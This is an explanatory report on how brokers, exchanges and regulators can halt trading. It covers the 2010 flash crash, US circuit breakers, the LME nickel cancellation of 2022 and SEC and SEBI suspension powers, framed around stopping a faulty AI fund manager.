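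A broker could in good faith set a very high credit limit for a national fund, because the limit reflects how much a client can afford to pay. A fund worth $1 trillion could lose $10 billion to a faulty program without its brokers worrying about payment. The public would bear that loss, because the limit is designed to protect the broker. Checks on price, size and duplicate orders would be more useful because they can catch a faulty order however rich the client is.

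A large fund would also spread its orders among several brokers. If it used ten and each allowed it $2 billion of purchases, a faulty AI manager could buy $20 billion of shares. If one broker stopped accepting its orders, the manager could still trade through the other nine. For the same reason, a minister could not freeze the fund by pressuring a single broker.

The fund's wealth would protect it less against a clearing house's demand. NSCC's premium depends on the size of a broker's unsettled trades relative to the broker's own capital, so a very large order through a small broker could leave the broker with a bill it cannot pay, even if the fund easily could. The fund can reduce this risk by using brokers with ample capital.

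A government that wanted to stop the fund through its brokers' deposits would find waivers easier to use than the formula, because any change to the formula would affect every broker. A clearing house under political pressure could waive the premium for other brokers, collect it in full from the one that serves the fund, and truthfully say that it had only applied its rules.

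## The exchange's automatic halts: the United States since 2010 and China in 2016

An exchange can stop everyone at once, while a broker can stop only its own customers. Since 1988, US exchanges have had rules that halt trading automatically when share prices fall far enough. Nobody has to diagnose a problem or hold a meeting first, which took Knight's staff most of their 45 minutes. But the halt starts only when prices move, and traders who know the rule may change their behaviour because of it.

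### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

Investors were already worried about European government debt when the main US share indices fell by 5 to 6% within minutes on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. The indices recovered almost as quickly. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, investigated what became known as the flash crash. Their report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), starts with one large sale.

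At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are futures on the S&P 500 index of large US companies and trade at CME in Chicago. Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010), a blog post that reproduces the official summary, also quotes a New York Times article according to which officials identified the seller as Waddell & Reed. Barclays Capital had supplied the execution algorithm, but the seller chose the settings. The algorithm aimed for 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price, and sold the contracts in 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of the same size, the company had combined manual trading with algorithms that took price and time into account, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

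High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the first contracts and soon began reselling them. This raised trading volume, and the algorithm sold faster because its pace depended on volume. Just after 2:45, high-frequency traders traded 27,000 contracts among themselves in 14 seconds but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Buy orders waiting to be filled had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning.

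At 2:45:28, an automatic CME safeguard called Stop Logic paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, and when trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise. The algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause and kept selling until about 2:51, so more than half of the sale took place while prices were recovering. The market could absorb these later sales because the pause had given buyers time to return.

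CME Group (2010) claimed that the pause ultimately led to the day's rally. In testimony, it also pointed out that futures stopped falling at the pause while shares, which had no such safeguard, fell further. The comparison supports the claim, but the exchange was judging its own tool on a single event, and buyers might have bought at those prices anyway. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that members of a committee advising the regulators thought the pause had worked well but might need to last longer than five seconds in future.

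In the stock market, many market makers' programs had their own automatic pauses, which started when prices moved past preset limits. Staff then had to check whether the prices were real, how much risk the firm was carrying and whether exchanges might later cancel its trades. Many firms stopped trading altogether. Each had a good reason, but together they removed most of the buyers for some shares while customers' sell orders kept arriving. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their levels a few minutes earlier. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. The exchanges cancelled these trades that evening. A halt for everyone would have given the firms time for the same checks without leaving their customers to trade at such prices.

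The United States already had a market-wide circuit breaker, but it was not triggered because the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies fell by about 9%, short of the first threshold of 10%. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) shows that even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading, because the rules allowed no first-level halt after 2:30 p.m. The exchanges and FINRA set up the group with advisers from large trading firms and fund managers.

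### Price bands for single shares

The exchanges responded to the flash crash with pauses for single shares and later replaced them with price bands. The SEC approved the bands and new market-wide thresholds in May 2012, according to its *New Measures to Address Market Volatility*. The band extends 5% above and below the average price of the previous five minutes for most large companies' shares, and 10% for most smaller companies' shares.

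Suppose a large company's shares have traded at an average of $100 over the past five minutes. Nobody may trade them below $95 or above $105. If the lowest asking price drops to $95 and nobody buys, the share enters a "limit state", and buyers have 15 seconds to fill the sell orders at that price. If they do, trading continues. If they don't, the exchange that lists the share must declare a five-minute pause on every exchange and then reopen trading with an auction. The 15 seconds allow a single badly priced order to clear without a pause in trading.

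Because the band follows the average, it catches sudden falls but not slow ones. A share that lost 1% every five minutes would stay well inside its band and would fall 54% over a trading day of six and a half hours without triggering a pause.

### Halts for the whole market

The market-wide breaker compares the S&P 500 with its closing level on the previous trading day, so it does register a slow fall within one day. If the index closed at 7,700, the thresholds for the next day would be:

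| Fall | Index level | Reached before 3:25 p.m. | Reached at 3:25 p.m. or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 7,161 | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | 6,699 | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% | 6,160 | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day. If the index fell to 7,161 at 10:00 a.m., trading would stop until 10:15. If it then rose to 7,400 and fell back to 7,161, trading would not stop again unless the index reached 6,699.

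No one decides when these halts start or end, but they depend on an index that a private company, S&P Dow Jones Indices, calculates every second. The processor that distributes US share prices compares the index with the thresholds, and when the index crosses one, the exchanges stop trading in more than 9,000 securities. The MWCB Working Group called the index calculation a single point of failure because it had no fully independent backup, although the company said it intended to create one.

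The group still preferred an index to the price of a single traded product. In December 2020, a burst of orders pushed the price of a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 from about $365 to $378 and back to $367.50 in less than a second. If a halt depended on such a price, one trader with enough money or a faulty enough program could trigger it, whereas moving an average of 500 companies' share prices by 7% is much harder.

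Futures halts were not fully automatic either. CME did not receive the data feed that carried the halt messages, so its staff joined a conference call with the other exchanges and stopped futures trading by hand. In March 2020 this took about a minute each time, and traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts in the meantime.

### Longer hours, fewer automatic stops

The daytime bands changed little in 2025 and 2026. The LULD Plan's *LULD 2025 Annual Report*, the exchanges' own review, found no need to adjust them. The larger change was overnight trading. On 10 April 2026, the SEC allowed Nasdaq to extend its trading from 16 to 23 hours a day on weekdays, according to Arnold & Porter's *SEC Approves Nasdaq Proposal To Expand Trading Hours* (2026). Nasdaq and four other exchanges planned to begin overnight trading on Sunday 6 December, as Mint's *Nasdaq, NYSE Arca, and more* reported that week.

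Night trading has its own price bands, set out in the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026). They stay fixed from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. The exchange that lists a share takes its official closing price and its last sale price before 7:45 p.m., then sets the lower limit 20% below the lower price and the upper limit 20% above the higher one. A share that closed at $100 and last traded at $95 could trade between $76 and $120.

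If the price reaches either limit, trading does not pause automatically. The listing exchange may halt the share if it judges this necessary, for example because traders keep sending orders outside the band, and the share then stays closed for the rest of the night. The SEC accepted this because more buyers and sellers are likely to be trading in the next session. The bands and the lack of automatic pauses follow the practice of existing overnight trading platforms. The exchanges will collect data on night trading before they propose permanent rules.

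The market-wide breaker starts monitoring the index only at 9:30 a.m. In its position paper *Market-wide circuit breakers*, the trading firm Optiver argues for extending coordinated halts to the hours before the market opens. CME's stock index futures have their own overnight price limit, which CME widened from 5% to 7% in October 2020 on the advice of an industry task force.

The new night rules replace an automatic five-minute pause with a discretionary stop that could last almost seven hours. An automated fund can trade through the night with few staff at work, and a halt at 10 p.m. could leave it unable to sell a share until 4 a.m. Such a fund therefore has reason to set tighter limits of its own at night.

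### 1,278 pauses in one morning

The price bands faced their first severe test on 24 August 2015, after worries about China's economy led to heavy selling worldwide. According to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), the largest fund tracking the S&P 500 was already down more than 5% before the US market opened, and E-Mini futures had reached their 5% overnight limit. The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports 1,278 single-security halts. The index fell by less than 6%, which was not enough to trigger the market-wide breaker.

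Most of the halts were in exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a basket of assets and whose shares trade all day like a company's. An SEC commissioner cited an estimate of more than 1,000 ETF halts, about 85% of the total, according to Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*. Some funds traded far below the value of their assets, so people who sold shares in those funds that morning lost money even if the assets later recovered.

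Gerig and Murphy found in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* that these halts came after trading volume had surged and market makers had withdrawn. Halts can contribute to market makers withdrawing, because a market maker prices an ETF from the shares in its basket and sells those shares to offset the risk of buying the fund. If some of the shares are paused or have not yet opened, the market maker can do neither reliably and may bid much less for the fund or not bid at all. Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016) adds that the exchanges made matters worse by responding at different times and in different ways.

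Later evidence supports paying closer attention to how trading restarts. Some exchanges limit how far the price may move in a reopening auction and extend the auction if the new price would fall outside that limit. The MWCB Working Group found that, after the market-wide halts of March 2020, ETFs on exchanges with this rule were less likely to be paused again within half an hour. Nasdaq, which did not have the rule at the time, has since adopted it.

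### Four halts in March 2020

Before 2020, the market-wide breaker had halted trading on only one day, in October 1997. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the S&P 500 fell through the 7% threshold four times in eight trading days.

| Date | Start of halt (Eastern time) | Lowest level of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
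| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

On 16 March the halt came one second after the opening, before most of the 500 companies' shares had gone through their opening auctions. Some members of the industry task force had questioned such early halts after the first one. The task force eventually advised keeping them because the first minutes of trading are often the most volatile and traders had learned how the simple rule worked.

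The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Every share in the index reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, and prices became less volatile afterwards. However, the group mostly compared these four days with other days, so it could not show what would have happened on the same days without a halt. Its members also ran or traded under the system they were assessing.

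Two other studies give partial support. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that price swings and trading costs rose immediately after trading resumed, but so did trading volume, and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen most. The World Federation of Exchanges, an industry group, found that prices steadied and selling pressure eased after the halts. These results suggest that the halts brought in buyers. The halts did not reverse the losses, but there was no reason to expect them to, because the pandemic was a real threat to companies' profits.

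### The magnet effect

Traders who expect a halt may hurry to sell before it starts. Their sales push the price towards the breaker's threshold and trigger the halt they feared. Economists call this the magnet effect.

Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing showed in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* that it does not require panic. As MIT Sloan explains, they compared the same model market with and without a breaker, so any difference had to come from the breaker. The investors in the model disagree about how well shares will do, and the optimists borrow money to buy more. This is fairly safe while the market is open, because they can sell a few shares whenever the price falls and repay part of the loan. Once the market closes, they can't do this, and bad news before it reopens could wipe them out.

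The optimists therefore have to repay their loans before the market closes. To do so, they must sell shares to the pessimists, who will buy only at a lower price. All the investors can foresee this, so the price starts to drop before it reaches the threshold. The closer it gets, the more each piece of bad news moves it. As a result, the breaker lowers prices, makes them more volatile and raises the chance that the market will reach the threshold.

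The model leaves out the main benefit of a halt, which is time to find out what is happening. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy notes that models in which some traders know more than others, such as that of Greenwald and Stein (1991), are more favorable to circuit breakers. The flash crash fits those models better, since many firms withdrew when they could not tell whether the prices were real.

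China's breaker is the best-known example of a possible magnet effect. It took effect in January 2016 and used the CSI 300, an index of large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. A 5% move stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day of the year, the index fell by 5%, and within minutes of the reopening the loss reached 7%. The index hit both limits again on 7 January, and the market closed less than half an hour after opening. The regulator suspended the breaker from the next day.

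A trader who still held shares after the first halt knew that a further fall of two percentage points would prevent them from selling until the next day. Later in 2016, a US advisory subcommittee reported some evidence that selling had intensified as the Chinese market's fall approached 7%. But two days are a small sample, and investors had other reasons to sell, including weak economic news and the expected end of a ban on sales by large shareholders.

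The United States had made a similar mistake in 1997. Its circuit breaker then halted trading when the Dow Jones index fell by a fixed number of points. The first threshold equalled a 12% fall in 1988. Share prices then rose so much that by October 1997 it equalled only 4.5%, even though the exchanges had raised it early that year. On 27 October, the index reached this threshold at 2:36 p.m., and trading stopped for half an hour. Within 24 minutes of reopening, the index reached the second threshold, a fall of about 7%, and the market closed for the day. The industry concluded that the thresholds were too low, and that setting them so close together and the prospect of an early close might have added to the selling. In 1998 the exchanges changed the thresholds to falls of 10, 20 and 30%.

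The MWCB Working Group found no magnet effect at today's 7% and 13% thresholds. On 11 March 2020, the index fell just over 6% before rising again. On the four days with halts, it fell further after trading resumed but never reached 13%, though it came within a percentage point on 16 March. The group inferred that supply and demand were setting prices, and that the thresholds were not drawing prices toward them. It drew no conclusion about the 20% threshold, which the market has not reached under the present rules.

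This is weaker evidence than it appears. A price that keeps falling after the 7% halt does not show whether traders had rushed to sell before it. Three of the halts also came within six minutes of the opening, after futures had hit their overnight limit, so there was almost no trading before them to study. The World Federation of Exchanges used a better test, looking at trading just before the halts, and found that traders tended to hold back rather than rush to sell. But the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy noted that prices seemed to fall faster as they neared the threshold.

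The American and Chinese results can both be right. In the model, the pressure to sell comes from the risk of being unable to trade, and that risk is much smaller over 15 minutes than overnight. The US thresholds are also six or seven percentage points apart, so when the market reaches the first halt it is still far from the next. China's 7% threshold closed the market for the day, so the closest US equivalent is the untested 20% one. On this evidence, a short halt is unlikely to cause a rush to sell if the next threshold is far away, but a long halt may well cause one if prices are just above its threshold.

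### A price does not identify the faulty trader

A price trigger can detect a rapid fall but not its cause, so a 7% fall sets off the breaker whether a pandemic or a runaway program caused it. In 2010, CME's five-second pause worked without anyone identifying the seller, but it left the algorithm running. If buyers had not returned, the algorithm could have driven the price down again as soon as trading resumed.

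Large errors can also stay below the thresholds. Citigroup's mistaken sale in 2022 pushed a broad European index down by just over 4%, and a fall of that size in the S&P 500 would not have triggered a market-wide halt. The bands for single shares are more sensitive, but they react only to trades that move the price within minutes. If a faulty AI manager moved $2 billion a day from shares into unsuitable bonds, it would misplace a fifth of a $1 trillion national fund in 100 trading days, perhaps without causing a pause. To catch this, the fund would need a trigger based on its own holdings or losses.

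The same bluntness gives some protection against a politically motivated freeze. A minister cannot use a 7% threshold to stop one fund while others keep trading, and US exchanges need the SEC's approval to change the rule. The protection is weaker where exchange staff can halt a share at their discretion or suspend automatic limits. The new US rules allow discretionary halts at night, and the London Metal Exchange suspended its nickel price bands in March 2022.

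## The exchange's human decision: the London nickel market in March 2022

The London Metal Exchange (LME) is the world's main market for nickel, copper and other industrial metals. Early on 8 March 2022, its overnight staff switched off the automatic limits on nickel prices because traders kept reaching them. Over the next 79 minutes the price rose from $60,000 a tonne to more than $100,000. Senior managers halted nickel trading at 8:15 a.m. London time, and later that day the exchange cancelled about $12 billion of trades made since midnight.

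### The day before

Russia is a large producer of nickel, and its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 raised fears that sanctions would cut the supply. The price rose, causing losses for traders with short positions, who had sold nickel futures. As their losses grew, the LME's clearing house demanded larger deposits from their brokers. Many of these traders bought contracts to close their positions, which pushed the price up further and led to new demands for deposits. The High Court judgment in *R Elliott Associates LP Ors. v. The London Metal Exchange Anor* (Swift and Bright, 2023) cites a consultancy's finding that eight of the ten largest short positions were partly or wholly in private contracts outside the exchange. The LME therefore could not see how much more buying was likely.

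On Monday 7 March, nickel opened at $29,770 and closed at $48,075. By 2 p.m. the clearing house had demanded more than $7.4 billion in extra deposits. It made no more demands that day, partly because its managers feared that the demands were adding to the stress. At 4 p.m. a committee with the power to intervene in the market discussed a price limit that some exchange members had asked for. According to the FCA's notice of March 2025, the committee decided against a limit because it feared blocking a genuine price move and because most committee members expected the price to fall.

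An hour later, the closing prices showed that aluminium had fallen by 3%, although Russia is a major producer of both aluminium and nickel. A board member wrote that there "must be more to the story", and two managers replied that most of the rise in nickel came from short sellers buying to close their positions. That evening the exchange assured the FCA that it could still suspend trading, and said it would review the situation between 8 and 9 the next morning, although trading was due to reopen at 1 a.m.

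### The night of 8 March

Staff in Hong Kong, usually two people and sometimes only one, watched the market from 1 a.m. until 7:30 a.m. London time. Nobody had told them that senior managers were considering a halt. The London team wrote in its handover email that it had suspended the price bands, which reject orders too far from recent prices, several times that day, and that this could happen again.

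| London time | Price per tonne | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1:00 a.m. | Just under $50,000 | Trading opens |
| 2:54 a.m. | $53,980 | Hong Kong staff report a 12% rise by email |
| 4:49 a.m. | $60,000 | Hong Kong staff suspend the price bands |
| 5:44 a.m. | $70,000 | The price is still rising |
| 6:08 a.m. | $101,365 | The price peaks |
| 7:30 a.m. | Just above $80,000 | Senior managers meet and confirm a halt |
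| 8:15 a.m. | Above $80,000 | Nickel trading stops |
| 12:05 p.m. | No trading | The exchange announces that it is cancelling the day's trades |

The Hong Kong team had no authority to halt the market. Only senior managers could decide whether trading was still orderly, and all of them were in London and off duty. The team had phone numbers for managers to call in an emergency, and a written procedure required staff to report at once anything that might warrant a halt. But the LME had trained them to look for technical faults, mistaken orders and runaway algorithms, and had never taught them that an extreme price rise could itself be a reason to phone. One manager told the FCA that the exchange had not wanted to be "prescriptive" about when to call, so that experienced staff could use their judgement.

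In practice, the same team could switch off the price bands without asking anyone. No written policy mentioned this, but staff had been doing it in volatile markets since at least March 2021. On the morning of 7 March, the Hong Kong staff had hesitated because they couldn't tell which of the very high prices were mistakes, and London had told them that suspending the bands would be "fine". One or two junior employees could therefore remove the market's only automatic protection against a price spike, but they needed a senior manager to stop trading.

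Between 1:22 and 5:04 a.m. they sent five emails about the rising price and the bands, but to mailboxes that nobody watched overnight or to managers who were off duty. Knight's staff had missed warnings in much the same way. The 4:42 a.m. email reported a rise of almost 25%. Two hours later, a board member suggested going ahead with the halt if the price was still up by 20% or more at 7:30. By that measure, the exchange had grounds to stop trading before it suspended the bands.

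Sleep explains only part of the delay. Matthew Chamberlain, the LME's chief executive, woke at about 5:30 and had concluded by about 5:50 that the market was disorderly, according to Swift and Bright. About 41 of the 206 minutes between the suspension of the bands and the halt passed before he woke, and about 145 passed after he had reached his conclusion. Managers were working towards 9 a.m., when members of the exchange had to pay their next deposits. They drafted a notice, circulated it, met for 25 minutes and edited it again while trading continued. A phone call at 4:49 would have given Chamberlain more than an hour before the peak, but the exchange would still have had to decide faster to halt trading in that time.

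### Whether the bands would have held

The FCA and the High Court disagree about how much suspending the bands mattered. Staff had already widened one band on 7 March, from $2,350 to $6,000, which still limited the rise to $6,000 an hour. With the bands suspended, the price rose by $41,365 in 79 minutes. The FCA concluded that the suspension had let the price climb much faster. The High Court had earlier found that it made no real difference, because a trader whose order the bands rejected could contact the exchange, confirm the order was genuine and have it accepted.

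The FCA's conclusion is better supported than the court's. The FCA interviewed the Hong Kong staff, while the judges had no evidence of why the team suspended the bands and relied mainly on the exchange's chief operating officer. In its response to the FCA, reproduced in Markets Media's *First FCA enforcement and fine against a recognised investment exchange*, the LME accepted that the price had risen more quickly than it otherwise would have. But the court's point about the bands still matters for anyone designing an automatic limit, because a limit that staff widen whenever traders complain can only slow a price rise.

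### Undoing trades that people had already made

The halt stopped further trades but left the morning's trades standing. If the clearing house calculated deposits at $80,000 a tonne, its members would owe $19.75 billion by 9 a.m., and it expected at least five of them to default. At 9 a.m., Chamberlain and at least 24 other executives met remotely to decide what to do about the trades.

One option was to let the trades stand but calculate deposits from the previous day's closing price, which would have cut the deposits demanded to about $750 million. Adrian Farnham, the head of the clearing house, refused. Nobody knew what nickel was worth that morning, so the clearing house might hold too little money if a member failed, and he thought that even the smaller demand could cause defaults. The executives also considered changing the prices of the trades, but that would have bound people to deals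 they might never have made. Since nobody could say when the market had become disorderly, Chamberlain chose to cancel every trade made after the previous day's close, including those from the first minutes of the morning. The FCA puts their value at $13.4 billion, and the High Court puts it at about $12 billion.

Unlike the halt, the cancellation moved money from one side of each trade to the other. Suppose a trader sold one contract, for six tonnes, at $80,000 a tonne, and the price then returned to $48,000. The seller would gain $192,000 and the buyer would lose the same amount. Cancelling the trade would erase both the seller's gain and the buyer's loss, even though neither made a mistake or broke a rule.

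The halt had drawbacks too, but they affected everyone who wanted to trade nickel. In its first notice, the LME closed the market for "at minimum" the rest of the day and gave no end date. Trading resumed on 16 March with a limit on daily price moves, but the LME did not reopen nickel trading in Asian hours until March 2023.

A late halt also leaves more trades to cancel. Jane Street, a trading firm, made its nickel trades between 1:37 and 8:14 a.m., and two funds run by the investment firm Elliott made theirs between 4:23 and 8:07. Both firms were still trading more than two hours after Chamberlain concluded the market was disorderly.

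### What the courts asked of an emergency decision

Elliott said the cancellation had cost it $456 million in profits, and Jane Street put its loss at $15 million. They accepted the halt but challenged the cancellation. They argued that the LME had no power to cancel the trades, had heard from only one side, had not found out why the price had risen, and had irrationally rejected the alternatives. In November 2023 the High Court dismissed every part of their case.

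The exchange's rules let it cancel a trade where it "considers it appropriate". The judges, Swift and Bright, read this as a power for exceptional cases only, because the law behind the rule describes it that way. The firms had accepted the rule by choosing to trade on the exchange, and the judges thought that such well-advised traders must have understood it.

No law defines an orderly market. Chamberlain had asked whether anything in the supply of nickel, the economy or world politics could explain the price, and had decided that nothing could. He reached this view in about 20 minutes, using his phone and his knowledge of the market, and did not know that several traders had large short positions. The firms said that a short squeeze was a rational explanation that he should have discovered. The judges replied that he needed to know only whether the price had lost its connection with the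 value of physical nickel, not why. The consultants who later worked out the reason took months.

The firms argued, reasonably, that the exchange had time to consult them once nickel trading had stopped. The judges answered that the other metals were still trading, so members close to default could have kept making deals in those metals without anyone knowing whether they could pay. The exchange would also have had to trace the firms through their brokers, and the firms' answer was obvious in advance, since the sellers would want to keep their profits.

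The court asked whether the LME had the power, used it for a proper purpose, took reasonable steps to inform itself and reached a decision that a reasonable specialist could reach. It did not consider whether it would have made the same decision itself. Nobody took formal notes at either meeting, and the judges found it odd that the chief executive had not learned of the suspended bands before he cancelled the trades, but under this lenient test neither fact made the decision unlawful.

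In *Elliott Associates LP & Anor v The London Metal Exchange & Anor* (2024), the Court of Appeal dismissed Elliott's appeal and, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, endorsed almost all of the High Court's conclusions. The courts differed mainly on whether Elliott's trades were property. Brick Court Chambers' *Court of Appeal rejects $12 billion challenge to London Metal Exchange* (2024) explains that the law protects the exchange from damages claims over its work as a regulator, except for human rights claims. Elliott therefore had to show that it had been deprived of property. The High Court had held that the trades were not yet property because the clearing house had not finished processing them, but the Court of Appeal held that they were property. Linklaters' *Where public law and commercial contracts collide* explains that Elliott still lost because its rights in those trades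 had always been subject to the exchange's power to cancel them.

The Court of Appeal also thought the procedure fair because the market had been able to make representations before the cancellation, according to the law firm Watson Farley & Williams. The market had little time to do so, though. The exchange warned in its 8:15 a.m. notice that it might reverse trades, and nearly four hours later it announced that it would. But its executives had already agreed on cancellation at a meeting that ended by 10 a.m. The ruling may also protect an exchange less if it cancels trades after a more ordinary price swing. Mining Weekly's *Hedge fund Elliott loses appeal against dismissal of LME nickel lawsuit* reports that one of the judges called the price movement "a once in a generation event".

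### A lawful decision that still looked partial

The LME and its clearing house are profit-making companies with the same owner. The members they feared would default were also their customers, and the clearing house would have had to take over the positions of any that did. Several members contacted the exchange that morning to warn about the coming deposits. At 6:30 a.m. one of them told a board member that the LME now had to cancel the trades and go back to the London close, which it did. Before Chamberlain and his colleagues met, the sellers had no comparable chance to put their case.

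The High Court accepted that the executives were trying to prevent a chain of defaults, which would have harmed traders in every metal, and that they had learned nothing new from members' warnings. These findings are a good answer to the charge of favouritism, but an exchange that only wanted to protect its customers and its own clearing house would have cancelled the same trades and given the same reason. Outsiders could not tell from the decision alone which motive the exchange had, so they had to rely on what it disclosed.

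The LME's senior managers learned on about 9 March that the bands had been off during the spike, but they did not tell the FCA until 19 May, six weeks after the FCA had asked about the bands. The exchange had no reliable record of that night's settings and had to piece one together. The FCA did not allege deliberate deception, but it treated the inaccurate answers as an aggravating factor. In March 2025 it fined the LME £9.2 million, its first enforcement action against a British exchange of this type. The fine was for poor controls, training and escalation before the halt, not for the halt or the cancellation.

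A national fund could have both problems. A minister or fund director with sole power to stop its AI manager might be asleep when Asian markets open, which a duty rota could fix. But if the person on duty stands to gain or lose from the stop, deciding faster would not make the decision more credible.

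## The regulator's stop: US suspension powers and India's order against Jane Street

A financial regulator has no trading customers to rescue, so it avoids the conflict of interest that the LME faced in 2022. But a government appoints the regulator's members and may be able to dismiss them. In the United States, the SEC can suspend trading in one security on its own authority, but it needs the President's consent to close the whole stock market. In India, one member of the regulator's board barred Jane Street, one of the firms that had challenged the LME's cancellations, from the country's securities markets on 3 July 2025. The order came more than 17 months after the most profitable day of trading it described, and the ban lasted less than three weeks.

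### Three powers in one section of US law

Under Section 12(k) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, the SEC may suspend trading when, in its opinion, the public interest and the protection of investors require it. It may do so "summarily", without first hearing the companies or investors affected. The section separately allows the SEC to issue emergency orders.

| Power | Who must agree | Longest duration | Can the President end it early? |
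|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend one security | SEC | 10 business days | The section gives no such power |
| Suspend all trading | SEC and President | 90 calendar days | Yes |
| Issue an emergency order | SEC | 10 business days, or 30 calendar days in total if the SEC extends it | Yes |

A market-wide suspension takes effect only after the President has told the SEC that he does not disapprove. If the President doesn't reply, the market stays open. This makes a wrongful stop less likely, but it could also prevent a needed one if nobody can reach the President.

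During a major disturbance, the SEC can issue an emergency order that changes or suspends almost any rule of the securities markets or imposes new restrictions. In September 2008, it used one to ban short selling of financial companies' shares. These orders originally expired after ten business days. After the attacks of September 2001, the U.S. House of Representatives (2001) considered a bill to allow 30 business days, and up to 90 calendar days in some circumstances. Congress eventually set the limit at 30 calendar days, and the SEC can extend an order past ten business days only if it finds that the emergency still exists.

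A time limit gives little protection if the same body can keep renewing the stop. The SEC once kept a company's shares suspended for more than a year through consecutive ten-day orders. In *SEC v. Sloan* (1978), the Supreme Court held that the SEC could not issue consecutive orders based on the same facts. Anyone harmed by an order can ask a federal appeals court to review it, but the court can't pause the order unless it finds, after a hearing, that the SEC acted arbitrarily or unlawfully.

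The power to suspend one security is badly suited to stopping one fund, because it prevents everyone from trading that security and leaves a faulty fund free to trade all the others. Section 12(k) also exempts US government bonds from both kinds of suspension, and the CFTC regulates most futures. To freeze one fund's assets, the SEC would normally have to ask a court.

The same power would work better for a government that wanted to hurt or shield one company. Securities Lawyer 101 (2026), a US law blog, argues that the SEC could suspend the shares of companies that the US government links to China's military, without a new law or proof of fraud. The official list of these companies does not itself ban trading in their shares, so a suspension would add a penalty. A fund accused of nothing could not sell its shares in a suspended company on US markets for two weeks.

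### When the President can dismiss the commissioners

Closing the whole market requires approval from both the SEC and the President, and the halt expires by default after 90 days. The President can refuse a reckless SEC, but unless the commissioners can also refuse, the requirement doesn't protect against a President who wants the market closed.

On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court made it much harder for them to refuse. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, it ruled 6–3 that the President may remove members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, without cause. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Court overruled a 1935 decision that had let Congress protect such officials. The Court reasoned that officials who use executive power must answer to the President, so the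 President must be able to remove them.

The Court did not rule on SEC commissioners, but the President can very probably remove them at will too. The SEC writes binding rules, decides cases against firms and sues in federal court, and the Court counted all three as executive powers. The Congressional Research Service concludes that the President can now likely remove the members of dozens of similar commissions at will. SEC commissioners also had a weaker claim to protection than FTC commissioners, because the law that created the SEC never limited the President's power to remove them, and courts had only assumed that such a limit existed.

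A President who wants a halt could therefore dismiss the commissioners who oppose it. The SEC has up to five members, and the Senate must confirm any replacements, but removing two opponents may be enough to change the majority. Commissioners may also comply because they know they could be dismissed. The law requires only the SEC's approval for an emergency order, so a compliant commission could issue one at the President's request.

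The President can also refuse a market-wide halt that the SEC wants, end one early, or cancel an SEC emergency order. If share prices were an election issue, he could reopen a market that the SEC still considered unsafe.

The time limits and the Supreme Court's ban on stringing ten-day orders together apply whoever sits on the commission. But 90 days is long enough to cover the last weeks of an election campaign. A President would be more likely to hesitate because a market-wide halt would lock up millions of people's savings and everyone would know who had agreed to it.

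The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could still require a minimum number of commissioners to be present, or a larger majority, so that at least one member from the minority party would have to agree. If a stop needed four votes on the five-seat commission, a President who removed two opponents would leave three members, too few to order it. If it instead needed four-fifths of the members in office, the remaining three could order it by themselves. Requiring four votes even when seats are vacant protects better against a wrongful stop, but it could leave the commission unable to act in a real emergency.

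The power could instead go to officials whom the President cannot easily dismiss. On the same day as *Slaughter*, the Court upheld the limits on removing governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, citing the bank's "distinct historical tradition". Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, calls the Federal Reserve ruling narrow. The administration had not given the governor a chance to argue her case before it dismissed her. A President who follows the proper procedure can still remove a governor for cause. The three dissenting justices in *Slaughter* also questioned why only the central bank should be an exception.

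### The trading that India's regulator alleged

India's order against Jane Street named four of its companies and covered their bank accounts. The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) accused the firm of pushing an index of bank shares up and down to profit from options. The National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025) reproduces the order, whose findings are provisional. Jane Street denies manipulation and says it was doing index arbitrage, a common strategy that profits from gaps between the price of an index and the prices of the shares in it.

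The index, Bank Nifty, follows 12 Indian banks. Traders can buy put options, which gain value when the index falls, and call options, which gain when it rises. On the day an option expires, its payout depends on where the index closes. SEBI converted the options into the equivalent amount of shares and found that trading in them on 17 January 2024 was 353 times as large as trading in the banks' shares. A trader who could move the index by buying a small amount of shares could therefore profit on a much larger position in options.

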